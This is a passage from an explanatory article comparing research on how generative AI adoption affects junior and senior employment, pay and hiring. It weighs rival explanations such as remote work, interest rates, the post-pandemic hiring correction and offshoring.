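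In the same model, AI can also increase the hiring of juniors. If it saves the leading architect enough time to run three projects instead of one, she takes 15 novices, more than before, and the best methods spread faster. Ide thinks the early evidence fits a loss of good training places better than such an expansion, perhaps because AI does not yet save experts enough time. He cites press reports, which he calls anecdotal, of graduates joining smaller firms that previously struggled to attract them. To test the model, researchers would have to track which firms and mentors young people end up with. Foreign affiliates of multinationals are often productive employers, so if they take fewer juniors, some good training may be lost even when local firms hire the same people.

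### Where will the next seniors come from?

Klein Teeselink worries about the long-term effect on expertise. Young people have traditionally done tedious work for modest pay and become experts along the way. "If AI does those initial tasks, that pipeline dries up," he told Singh. He considers this one of the main policy problems that AI raises and sees no clear solution yet.

Such a shortage would develop slowly. In Gan's model, the number of seniors next year equals this year's number, minus those who leave, plus those who began as juniors several years earlier:

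*S*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)*S*ₜ + μ*N*ₜ₋ₗ

Here *S* is the number of seniors, δ the share who leave each year, *N* the number of novices, μ the share of novices who become seniors, and *l* the number of years this takes. Gan uses a δ of 3.3% in one scenario. At that rate, if a stable group of 100 seniors faced a permanent 20% cut in novices, its size would stay the same for *l* years and then start to fall. Ten years after the decline began, about 94 seniors would remain, and after 20 years about 90. The number would eventually settle at 80.

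The 3% fall in junior employment in the 41-country study would have a much smaller effect. Even if it applied to the whole economy and lasted, by the same formula there would be only 3% fewer seniors in the long run. The larger risk may be that the remaining juniors learn less. In Gan's model, people become good at evaluating work by doing it themselves, so a junior who only approves AI drafts may become senior without the judgment the role requires. He stresses that this part of the model is untested, probably because too little time has passed since ChatGPT's release.

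Beginners may also enter the field through jobs that involve less coding. Before Copilot, 72% of the junior technical workers in Raymond and Dillon's study started in roles with a lot of coding. Their estimates imply that adoption lowers this share to 52%. Nearly half would then start in other technical roles, where they may still learn how a company's systems work but would get less practice writing software.

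Firms could redesign the first job. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) outlines how this might work in the country's outsourcing industry, which recruits very large numbers of graduates. A new hire would start by answering calls, move on to the difficult cases that AI passes to a person, then evaluate AI conversations, design them, and finally supervise operations. Trainees would learn mainly by correcting AI output. Yet beginners may not recognize a wrong answer in a field they barely know, and Klein Teeselink observes that working with AI usually requires some expertise in the subject. Redesigning careers also costs money, and each firm has reason to hope that others will train the people it later needs. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* leaves open whether firms will make that investment or hire fewer juniors.

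## Do other studies find the same pattern?

Most researchers who have looked for a shift away from juniors have found one, in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Far fewer have found the senior growth that accounts for most of the 41-country result. Researchers also disagree about whether firms that adopt AI grow or shrink, partly because some compare occupations or firms by their exposure to AI, while others compare firms that use AI with firms that don't.

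### Fewer juniors in the United States and Europe

The 19% shortfall among young Americans comes from the records of ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed group of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations is now about 89% of its November 2022 level, which is 19% below the 110% it would have reached if it had grown as fast as in the others. About half of the gap reflects jobs added in less exposed occupations rather than jobs lost in exposed ones.

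The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But ADP's data have a larger share of large firms and exposed occupations than the American economy, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

Hosseini and Lichtinger's method is the closest to that of the 41-country study, because they also sort workers by rank and infer adoption from job advertisements. They use résumés and postings that cover about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms from 2015 to early 2025. A firm counts as an adopter once it has advertised for at least one "GenAI integrator", someone who will build generative AI into the firm's work or run it. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had adopted by this measure, which was less than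 4% of the firms, but they employed about 16% of the workers.

Junior employment at these adopters kept pace with junior employment at other firms until the end of 2022. It then fell by about 9% relative to the others within six quarters. The result was about the same when the researchers compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, so a firm-wide downturn can't explain the fall. When they counted time from each firm's first integrator advertisement instead of from the start of 2023, the fall was 8% after eight quarters. The losses were larger in occupations with high AI exposure.

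Klein Teeselink studied exposure to AI in Britain before he and Chandar studied adoption. According to King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025), he analyzed millions of job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. He found that employment at firms with highly exposed workforces fell by 4.5% and junior positions by 5.8%. Employment fell by 9.6% at high-paying firms and hardly changed at low-paying ones. The university describes the loss as almost entirely junior. If a typical firm had lost only junior posts, juniors would have to hold about 78% of its posts (4.5 ÷ 5.8). Either "junior" covers most of the workforce in this study or senior posts fell slightly too.

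Raymond and Dillon had the most direct measure of adoption, since they used GitHub's own records of which of their 5,414 firms bought Copilot and when. Before Copilot appeared, the typical firm made about 55 technical hires a quarter. Their estimates imply that adoption cut this to about 39. For a firm with 8,000 employees, the sample average, that reduction is at most 0.2% of the workforce each quarter. An early software review had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals. If the review had merely coincided with a general squeeze on spending, that hiring should have fallen.

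Raymond and Dillon also looked at India, where many of these companies have their main offshore engineering offices, which resemble the foreign affiliates in the 41-country study. They found no sign that adopters moved hiring there, and their point estimates suggest that hiring slowed somewhat more in India than at headquarters. This supports the idea that a parent's decision to adopt AI affects hiring at its offices abroad, although they found a slowdown rather than growth.

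Junior job losses also look similar in the United States and the European Union. *Across the Atlantic*, by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, compares large firms in the two regions using online career records up to October 2025. It measures changes between occupations within each firm, so that cuts throughout a company are not mistaken for an effect of AI. After 2022, early-career employment fell in both regions, and it fell more in groups more exposed to AI. The declines were about the same size in both regions after the researchers removed shocks to whole firms.

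The "early career" groups are defined by rank (entry-level and junior), not age. The averages also combine occupations with very different results. In the United States, the losses that accompanied AI exposure were mainly in large, highly exposed occupations, whereas in Europe they were more closely associated with changes at entry level.

### What happens when AI agents spread

Most of these studies cover a period when people used AI mainly through chatbots and coding assistants. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) examines the more recent spread of agents. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. Agents accounted for 8.5% of the text these models processed in September 2025 and 76.8% a year later.

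The researchers don't observe which firms use agents. They infer each firm's exposure from its share price, using a regression of this form:

*r* = α + β*F* + γ*m* + ε

Here *r* is the firm's stock return in a given week, *F* is that week's growth in the use of agents, and *m* is the return on the whole stock market. Both returns are measured after subtracting the interest rate on safe assets. In weeks when the use of agents grows quickly, a firm with a high β tends to do better than expected from the market's return. The researchers estimate β from the latest 26 weeks and update it every month.

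One study matched 1,784 listed companies to 34.8 million American job postings. At firms whose β was one standard deviation higher, postings grew by 2.11% less over the following six months and by 3.20% less over nine. The study also held each firm's β at its value just before September 29, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent. Over the next six months, postings grew by 4.73% less at firms whose β was one standard deviation higher.

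Non-senior postings grew by 4.54% less, while the estimate for senior postings was not statistically significant. Borri and colleagues also tested the difference between the two groups directly and found it significant at the 5% level. Without that test, the contrast would be weak evidence, because a small sample of senior postings could also produce an insignificant estimate.

β remains an indirect measure. A share price may rise with the use of agents because investors expect the firm to save on staff, or because they expect it to sell more software. A regression on 26 weekly observations is also imprecise. The researchers found that firms with a β one standard deviation higher were 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in regulatory filings during the next six months, which is reassuring but a small difference. And fewer postings need not mean fewer employees.

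The 41-country study's data end only six months after the release of Claude Code 2.0, so they provide little evidence about how agents affect juniors. If Borri and colleagues are right, data from the rest of 2026 may show larger losses for juniors.

### Has junior pay fallen?

IESE Business School's *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility* (2025), which the school updated in October 2026, describes a working paper by Mireia Giné, José Azar and Javier Sanz-Espín on American wages since ChatGPT's launch. In the most exposed service industries, pay fell by about 7.5% in junior positions and 3.2% in mid-level ones, and held steady in senior ones. Junior pay fell for longer-term employees as well as young recruits, which suggests that rank matters independently of age.

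The size of the fall depends on whose pay the researchers measured. Wages in highly exposed industries fell by 4.9% in government data, which mostly cover people already in their jobs. Advertised wages fell by 8.7% and starting wages for new hires by 10.8%. Klein Teeselink found that advertised salaries in highly exposed British occupations fell by 6.3%, or £2,951. Even so, average pay at the exposed British firms rose by more than £1,300, because they employed fewer low-paid juniors.

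Other researchers have found no such fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment adjusts rather than base pay, Borri and colleagues find no decline in advertised wages at exposed firms, and the Danish central bank's economists find that adopters' wages did not respond. Comparisons between firms may miss a fall in wages, because if graduates' market wage falls, firms with and without AI can both pay less, and the gap between them stays at zero. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *Prompting Change*, give this as a partial explanation for their result. It doesn't explain why Brynjolfsson and colleagues find so little in the payroll records, since they compare occupations, but they do leave out bonuses and other variable pay.

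### Senior growth is harder to find

The 41-country study differs most from the others on senior workers, whose employment it found had grown by 6.7%, according to Business Standard. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that senior employment had been growing faster at American adopters than at non-adopters since 2015, and that its growth did not change noticeably after 2022. Raymond and Dillon found no change in the number of experienced software engineers that adopters hired.

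The junior share can fall because firms employ fewer juniors or because they employ more seniors. If a firm with 30 juniors and 70 seniors loses 9% of its juniors and keeps the same number of seniors, its junior share falls from 30% to 28.1%. That drop of 1.9 percentage points matches the 41-country estimate.

The long head start of seniors at American adopters also suggests that the 41-country figure could be too high. Firms that advertise for AI specialists may have been adding senior staff for years anyway, and the estimate would include any of this growth that the instrument and the use of foreign affiliates did not remove.

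Both results could also be correct if adopters' affiliates gained senior workers while other employers lost them. Total senior employment in exposed occupations would then stay about the same. That would fit the payroll records, in which experienced workers in exposed occupations did no better or worse than those in other occupations. But those records cover only the United States, and experienced workers do not always hold senior posts.

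Timing may also explain the difference. Hosseini and Lichtinger's data end about a year before those of the 41-country study, and Raymond and Dillon measure hiring only in the first year after a software review. If firms take two or three years to find new work for experienced staff, both pairs may have looked too early.

### Two conflicting results from Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and teachers. The latest round, in late 2024, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The researchers linked the answers to official records of jobs, earnings and hours up to December 2024. They compared workers who used AI chatbots with those who did not, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not.

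Neither comparison showed an effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out average changes of more than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots also hired and lost the same kinds of people as before. Early-career employment declined in Danish occupations exposed to AI, as it had in the United States, but adopting workplaces did not drive the decline.

AI had changed the work, however, so the result for employment doesn't mean that these employers ignored it. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with an active AI policy had taken on new tasks because of the technology, such as reviewing its output, compared with 8% at other workplaces. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job.

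Bonin and colleagues reached a very different result in the same country. They used Statistics Denmark's annual survey of firms' AI use to identify firms that first adopted AI in 2023, and compared each firm's employment with a trend projected from its employment in 2021 and 2022. After two years, adopters had fallen about 6% further below trend than firms without AI, and by late 2025 the gap was about 11%. Adopters' employment was roughly 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below in others, with the largest losses among young graduates. The number of employees with less than two years at the firm fell by about 24%, which is consistent with a long slowdown in hiring.

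Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused this. A firm that adopts AI may be following a broader plan to stay small or cut costs. Projecting two years of growth almost three years ahead could also introduce error. If the projected trend were too steep by 4 percentage points a year for adopters but correct for other firms, adopters would seem to be about 11% behind by late 2025 even if AI had no effect. This error would grow at a nearly constant rate, as the measured gap roughly did. A steady reduction in hiring would produce the same pattern, so the two explanations can't be distinguished from the graph.

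Different definitions of adoption explain part of the conflict between the Danish results. About 40% of the workers Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed at workplaces that took no steps to promote AI had used a chatbot for work. They therefore compare more use with less use, which makes any effect look smaller. Their data also end a year earlier than the other study's. But even at the end of 2024, which both datasets cover, the other study finds a gap of about 6%, while Humlum and Vestergaard rule out changes above 2%.

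The figures in this table measure different things, so their directions are easier to compare than their sizes:

| Study | Data | Comparison | Exposure or adoption | Age or rank | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* | 41 countries, to March 2026 | Affiliates of adopters and of other firms | Adoption | Rank | Seniors +6.7%, juniors −3% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls, to June 2026 | More and less exposed occupations | Exposure | Age | 19% shortfall at ages 22–25 |
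| Hosseini and Lichtinger | US résumés and postings, to early 2025 | Adopters and other firms | Adoption | Rank | Juniors −9% |
| King's College London | UK profiles and postings, 2021–2025 | More and less exposed firms | Exposure | Rank | Juniors −5.8% |
| Raymond and Dillon | Large multinationals, to June 2025 | Early and late software reviews | Adoption | Rank | Junior software engineers' hiring −40% |
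| Bagnoli and colleagues | Large US and EU firms, to October 2025 | Occupations within firms | Exposure | Rank | Similar early-career declines |
| Borri and colleagues | US job postings, 2025–2026 | More and less exposed listed firms | Exposure | Rank | Non-senior postings −4.5% |
| IESE Business School | US wages, 2022–2026 | Exposed service industries | Exposure | Rank | Junior pay −7.5% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish surveys and registers, to December 2024 | Workplaces with and without chatbot policies | Adoption | Career stage | No effect above 2% |
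| Bonin and colleagues | Danish survey and registers, to late 2025 | 2023 adopters and firms without AI | Adoption | Age | Total employment −11% |

### Why exposure and adoption give different answers

Raymond and Dillon argue that both kinds of comparison can mislead, in opposite directions. Between January 2022 and December 2024, the average monthly hiring rate at firms that never bought Copilot fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. An exposure study would count this kind of slump as part of AI's effect. Raymond and Dillon estimate that occupation-wide contractions account for at least half of the decline in technical hiring after 2022.

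Studies of adopters tend to err in the opposite direction, because adopters were often already growing faster. Raymond and Dillon avoid both errors by using the dates of software reviews, but this limits them to one product at one kind of company.

A comparison between firms also misses any effect that reaches adopters and non-adopters alike. If employers generally recruit fewer graduates because they expect AI to do the work soon, junior employment falls everywhere and the gap between the two groups may be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard's finding is therefore strong evidence that early chatbot programs did not reduce junior employment at the workplaces that ran them, but weaker evidence that AI had no part in Denmark's early-career decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider comparing adopters with other firms a promising way to learn about causes, but they cite Chandar and Klein Teeselink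 on the difficulties, which include anticipation and poor measures of adoption.

Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that mentions of AI skills in job postings reveal much about who uses a chatbot. Their criticism applies to the 41-country study and to Hosseini and Lichtinger, who checked their measure by searching employees' descriptions of their own jobs. Mentions of generative AI in those descriptions rose much more at adopters than at other firms after ChatGPT's launch. Job postings therefore identify firms where some people began using AI in their work, but they are little guide to whether the rest of the staff did.

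### Why do small Danish firms shrink while multinationals' affiliates grow?

By late 2025, Danish firms that had adopted AI and had fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff were about 15% below their earlier path, while larger adopters were still on theirs. The 41-country study instead found suggestive evidence of modest growth at affiliates of multinationals. The two studies differ in country, period, measure of adoption and type of firm, and other evidence helps separate the effects of these differences.

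Differences between countries explain the least of the variation in the studies' results. Two teams found different effects within Denmark, while the declines for junior workers at large American and European firms were similar in size. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, Danish employers can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones, so labor law is unlikely to have made Denmark's response unusual.

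Differences in period matter more, but they don't explain the direction of the gap. The estimated Danish loss nearly doubled during 2025. If losses grow everywhere with time, Chandar and Klein Teeselink should have found a larger loss, because their 41-country data run a few months longer than the Danish data. Some of their adopters started long after 2023, so on average they may have had less time to adjust. That could explain a smaller loss, but it could hardly explain growth.

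How adoption is measured may explain some of the growth, because firms identified through job advertisements tend to be expanding. In a survey, a firm can answer "yes" when a few employees use AI to write text, and about half of the Danish adopters said that AI had not yet been profitable for them. But differences in measurement can't explain the split within Denmark, where large and small firms answered the same survey.

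Firm size therefore fits the evidence best. Several studies of larger firms also find little change in total employment. Raymond and Dillon detected no change in overall technical headcount at companies that averaged 8,000 employees. *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that AI raised labor productivity at European firms by 4% on average in the short run without changing employment. Medium and large firms gained most, and firms that also invested in software, data and training benefited more. A large company can more easily afford such investments, and it has more places to move people whose tasks have disappeared.

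When small firms shrink the most, the average decline per firm can also be much larger than the decline in total employment. In a hypothetical group of 100 adopters, 70 are small firms with 30 employees each and 30 are large firms with 500 each. If every small firm falls 15% below trend and every large one stays on it, the average firm is 10.5% below trend, but the group has lost only 315 of its 17,100 jobs, or 1.8%. Bonin and colleagues likewise find that shrinking adopters employ too few people to affect total employment in Denmark.

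There are also reasons to doubt the size explanation. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Bonin and colleagues put the average loss at about 8% after two years, and they found the same general pattern when they gave more weight to firms with more employees. In the example of 100 adopters, that weighting would have removed most of the loss. The June result is therefore hard to reconcile with the September finding that large adopters lost nothing, and it suggests that the difference between small and large firms may be less clear than the later paper implies.

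Large firms without AI are also becoming rare, which makes any effect of AI on large firms harder to detect. Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed a survey of about 5,000 firms for the European Central Bank. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026), almost 90% of businesses with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 60% of those with fewer than ten. The few large firms that don't use it may be unusual in other ways. Bonin and colleagues warn that by 2025 firms without AI were no longer a credible comparison group, which is why they study firms that adopted AI in 2023.

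Not all small companies that adopt AI shrink. *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, a study by the expense management company Ramp of its own clients, reports that small businesses adopt AI less often than others but use it more intensely when they do. Companies with venture capital are especially likely to use AI. Investors fund these companies to grow quickly, so they would probably have hired more people even without AI. Ramp also has a commercial interest in a favorable result. Still, a young technology firm and a family-owned accounting practice may respond to AI in opposite ways, even if both have 40 employees.

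Subsidiaries further complicate the comparison. A Danish subsidiary with 40 employees is small by headcount but belongs to a large corporate group. If such subsidiaries keep growing while independent Danish firms of the same size shrink, membership in a large group matters more than local headcount. Researchers could test this directly by adding data on foreign ownership and the parent's use of AI to Denmark's employment registers.

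Even then, size would explain only why large adopters avoid losses. It would not explain why affiliates gain seniors or why the studies differ on occupations. Large Danish adopters moved employment out of exposed occupations while keeping total headcount on trend, whereas at the adopters in the 41-country study, computer and mathematical roles grew and seniors moved toward exposed work. Multinationals may place technical teams at their affiliates to serve the whole group, which few purely Danish firms would do, but none of these studies tests that explanation.

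## Could something other than AI explain the shift?

Generative AI spread while interest rates rose, companies shed staff they had hired during the pandemic boom, and working from home became permanent in many offices. Each of these changes could have reduced junior employment. Comparing adopters' affiliates with other affiliates removes a rival cause only if it affects both groups equally:

remaining error = effect on adopters' affiliates − effect on comparison affiliates

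Higher interest rates would bias the estimate only if they changed junior employment by different percentages at the adopters' affiliates and the comparison affiliates. If they cut it by 12% at the adopters' affiliates and 10% at the others, for example, the estimate would be off by about 2 percentage points, two-thirds of the 3% junior decline that Business Standard reports from the study. Slightly greater sensitivity to interest rates among adopters could therefore produce much of the junior result. But another cause would also have to explain the growth in senior employment, which accounts for most of the fall in the junior share.

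### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that it is too early to blame AI for the fall in junior hiring, because the occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that moved to remote work. Beginners need supervision and learn partly by watching colleagues and asking them questions. Lambert and Schindler cite research by Emanuel and colleagues, which found that engineers received 18.3% more feedback when they worked near their teammates, and that younger engineers benefited most. Emanuel and colleagues also estimate that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates since 2019.

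Lambert and Schindler model a junior as an investment. In simplified notation, a junior is worth

*V*ⱼ = (π + λ*V*ₛ) ÷ (*r* + λ + δ)

to the firm, where π is the yearly profit on the junior's work after pay and supervision, λ the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, *V*ₛ the value of a senior, *r* the interest rate and δ the rate at which juniors leave. If juniors and seniors are equally costly to recruit, the junior share of hiring is *V*ⱼ ÷ (*V*ⱼ + *V*ₛ).

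Remote work could shift hiring toward experienced workers even if a firm automates nothing. Suppose a senior is worth €200,000, a junior earns the firm €10,000 a year, λ is 0.25, δ is 0.20 and *r* is 5%. A junior is then worth €120,000, and juniors make up 37.5% of hiring. If remote work slows learning so that λ falls to 0.20, and extra supervision costs €5,000 a year, a junior is worth only €100,000 and the share falls to 33.3%.

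To test the idea, Lambert and Schindler used 407 million job postings and online career records of 243 million new hires from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They scored each occupation's exposure to AI using ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and its exposure to remote work by the share of its 2021 and 2022 postings that offered remote work at least one day a week or, more generally, some remote work. Across 683 occupations, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. Software developers and accountants are near the top of both, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

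They then estimated how the junior share of new hires changed between 2017–2019 and 2023–2025 in more exposed occupations. When they tested AI alone, one standard deviation more exposure went with a fall of 1.34 percentage points. Remote work alone gave a fall of 1.69 points. When they included both, the remote-work estimate shrank slightly, to 1.42 points, while the AI estimate shrank much more, to 0.41.

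The AI estimate shrinks because the two exposures overlap:

AI estimate alone = AI estimate with both + (remote-work estimate with both × overlap)

−1.34 ≈ −0.41 + (−1.42 × 0.65)

Their estimates imply an overlap of 0.65, which means that an occupation one standard deviation higher in AI exposure tends to be about 0.65 standard deviations higher in remote-work exposure. If both measures are equally good, remote work therefore accounts for about 0.9 of the 1.34 points that AI seemed to explain.

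That condition is doubtful. The remote-work score records what employers actually offered, while the AI score estimates only what AI could do. Lambert and Schindler simulated a world in which AI was the true cause but its score contained as much random noise as information, and the shift was wrongly attributed to remote work in only 4.8% of cases. But the errors in AI exposure scores are not random. Clerical workers, for example, use AI far less than their scores predict. When Lambert and Schindler tried other scores, remote work had the larger estimate in 21 of 24 combinations. Two of the three exceptions arose when they measured whether a job could be done at home rather than whether employers offered remote work, which makes the remote-work score more comparable to the AI score.

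Their evidence on what firms actually did avoids part of this problem. They matched firms with similar exposure to both technologies and compared those that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–2022 with those that had not. The junior measures, which cover both new hires and postings open to people with little experience, later fell by 0.97 to 1.33 points more at the firms that had advertised such jobs. They could not run the same test for AI because they had no equally broad measure of which firms had adopted it.

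### The reply from the payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer this critique in three ways. First, they split occupations by whether people can do the work from home. In both groups, young workers fared worse in the occupations more exposed to AI. Bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks, for example, are exposed to AI but can't easily work from home.

They also added Lambert and Schindler's own remote-work measure to their regressions. The table shows how much less employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026, in percentage points:

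| Other differences between occupations taken into account | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Remote work offered in postings | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether the work can be done at home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Remote work offered, interest rates and degrees together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

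Controlling for remote work removes little of the gap. Controlling for education removes about half of it among firms observed since 2018 and more than two-thirds among those observed since 2021. With all three controls, the remaining estimates are not statistically significant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran Lambert and Schindler's test on the payroll data and got the opposite result. With exposure to both AI and remote work included, one standard deviation more AI exposure was associated with a 1.52-point fall in the junior share of new hires by 2025, while remote-work exposure was associated with a 0.59-point rise.

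This reply shows that remote work can't explain the whole decline in young workers' employment at the American firms in the payroll data. It doesn't refute Lambert and Schindler's result for junior positions, because the payroll test defines juniors by age rather than rank. If a firm stops hiring junior analysts and hires 25-year-olds with two years' experience into the next rank, its junior share falls when measured by rank but may not when measured by age. Lambert and Schindler also used online profiles rather than payrolls. Differences between countries are unlikely to explain why the two results differ, because remote work was also the stronger predictor when Lambert and Schindler looked at the United States alone.

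The results for jobs that people can't do from home are weaker evidence that AI explains the shift than they seem. Few of these jobs are in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to combine the top two fifths. Many are clerical jobs, where few people use AI. Employers may nevertheless be replacing receptionists with automated systems, but the long decline of routine office work could produce the same pattern.

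The result of the payroll test also depends on the base year. The AI estimate for 2018, relative to 2019, is −0.59 points, although generative AI hardly existed in workplaces in either year. The fall by 2025 is 1.52 points when measured from 2019, but 0.93 points when measured from 2018. The smaller fall still favors AI over remote work as the explanation, but less strongly.

### Could remote work explain the result for affiliates?

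Lambert and Schindler criticize studies that compare occupations by exposure, but accept that much of the other research avoids the problem. The 41-country study compares companies by adoption, so the overlap between exposure scores doesn't directly undermine it. But companies that embraced remote work may also adopt AI sooner. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence of this from *Organizational Technology Ladders*, the American study that identified AI users from job postings.

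A company's remote-work policy can also apply to its foreign offices, so looking at affiliates doesn't necessarily rule out remote work as the cause. A flat gap before adoption doesn't rule it out either. Most companies went remote in 2020 or 2021, but in Lambert and Schindler's career records the junior share of hiring fell mainly after 2022. An affiliate could therefore go remote in 2021, adopt AI in 2023 and lose juniors from 2023 onward because of remote work. In an event study, this delayed effect would look like an effect of AI.

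Remote work also fits the growth in senior hiring better than most other alternatives to AI do. Across the four countries, average senior hiring after 2022 was 5% to 21% above its earlier level, while hiring into the rank just above entry level was 12% to 26% below its own earlier level. Seniors' shift toward AI-exposed occupations doesn't rule out remote work as the cause, because those occupations also tend to be remote-friendly.

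The size of the effect is a better reason to doubt that remote work explains everything. Lambert and Schindler estimate that offering remote work lowers the junior share of a firm's new hires by up to 1.33 points. At an affiliate that replaces a quarter of its staff each year, a drop of 1.33 points would lower the junior share of all staff by about 0.3 points in the first year and 0.8 points after three years. That is less than half of the 1.9 points in the 41-country study, even if every adopter had gone remote and no comparison affiliate had. The calculation is rough because Lambert and Schindler counted a firm as remote if it advertised even one remote post. The effect could be considerably larger at firms where most people work from home.

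Chandar and Klein Teeselink could test this with their job-posting data by comparing adopters only with affiliates that offered similar amounts of remote work in 2021 and 2022. Lambert and Schindler likewise call for measures of firms' AI adoption that vary independently of remote work.

### Higher interest rates

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make companies postpone expansion. They also reduce the value of both beginners, whose value to a firm lies largely in the future, and experienced recruits. In the earlier example, raising *r* from 5% to 8% cuts a junior's value by 19% and a senior's by 17%, so the firm hires fewer of both, but the junior share of hiring falls only from 37.5% to 36.9%.

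A general hiring slowdown can still lower the junior share of all staff. If an affiliate with 30 juniors and 70 seniors promotes five juniors in a year and recruits nobody, it ends up with 25 juniors and 75 seniors, even if nobody leaves. Young graduates suffer most from such a slowdown because they are looking for their first job.

Job postings give some support to the idea that a general slowdown explains the shift. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* summarizes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that postings for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since a peak in spring 2022. A general slowdown would produce this pattern, and the decline began before ChatGPT was released. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* cites studies by Fairlie and Wu and by the OECD that found no distinct fall in junior hiring, or no rise in unemployment,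 after language models appeared.

The payroll evidence suggests that interest rates don't explain the shift. Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap for young workers almost unchanged. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software or consulting. The timing is more persuasive, since the gap kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall.

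Higher interest rates can't easily explain why adopters' affiliates gained seniors relative to other affiliates. Comparing affiliates in the same country removes the common effect of that country's rates, but companies still differ in how much they depend on borrowing. A parent that financed rapid growth with debt might cut recruitment throughout the group when rates rise, and fast-growing companies are also more likely to adopt AI. But such a parent would normally slow senior hiring too.

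### The correction after the hiring boom

Companies that hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 later had reason to recruit fewer. Suppose adopters' affiliates had expanded junior employment by 20% during the boom and comparison affiliates by 10%, and both then returned to their old levels. Junior employment at the adopters' affiliates would fall by about 8% relative to the others, even if AI had no effect.

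Raymond and Dillon found that AI adopters had been hiring faster. Researchers can detect this with an event study if the gap in junior employment was already widening before adoption. But the data in the 41-country study start in January 2021, so for a company that adopted AI in early 2023, the period before adoption falls almost entirely within the boom. Data from 2018 and 2019 would show whether the company's staffing had returned to normal or fallen below it.

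In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data for the United States, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall undid the boom, returning the exposed occupations to their earlier relative position by November 2022. The other 17 points came afterward, so a correction alone can't account for them.

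The fall also extends beyond technology companies, which had some of the best-known hiring booms. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the estimate for young workers, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. These results also count against the explanation that the fall came from a change in American tax law, which stopped companies from immediately deducting software development costs from 2022.

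The pandemic may have had a slower effect through education. If school and university closures left graduates less prepared, employers would have reason to prefer experienced people, especially for work that requires a degree. This could explain why controlling for education weakens the payroll result more than any other control does. The affiliate comparison should remove the effect of less prepared graduates if adopters and other foreign-owned businesses in a country recruit from the same pool, but it might not if adopters depend more on graduates.

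### Offshoring

A company can also reduce junior employment in an expensive country by moving routine work to a cheaper one. Remote work makes this easier, because a team that already communicates online can include someone in another country. Senior employment at the original office may even rise if experienced staff there coordinate the work abroad.

Local wages and labor laws affect adopters' affiliates and comparison affiliates in the same country alike, but a parent company's reorganization affects only its own affiliates. If AI adopters are also more willing to move work between countries, their affiliates in rich countries will lose juniors relative to comparison affiliates, and the study's estimate of AI's effect will include that loss. The larger junior losses in richer economies are as consistent with this explanation as with an effect of AI.

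The best evidence against offshoring as the explanation is Raymond and Dillon's finding that companies did not shift hiring to India after adopting GitHub Copilot. But the finding covers technical work and one main destination, so it is weak evidence about invoice processing or customer service, or about companies that moved jobs to Poland or the Philippines.

Adding up each group's employment across all 41 countries would be more informative. Suppose a company's affiliates in Britain and Canada lose 100 juniors while its affiliates in Brazil and India gain 90. Relocation would then explain nearly all of the British and Canadian loss, but it would explain little if the other affiliates gained only 10. The count would still miss work sent to an outside contractor, whose employees aren't on the company's staff.

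### Cuts in anticipation of AI, or to pay for it

Some employers may stop recruiting juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon. In those cases, AI is a cause of the drop in junior hiring even though it has not taken over any tasks.

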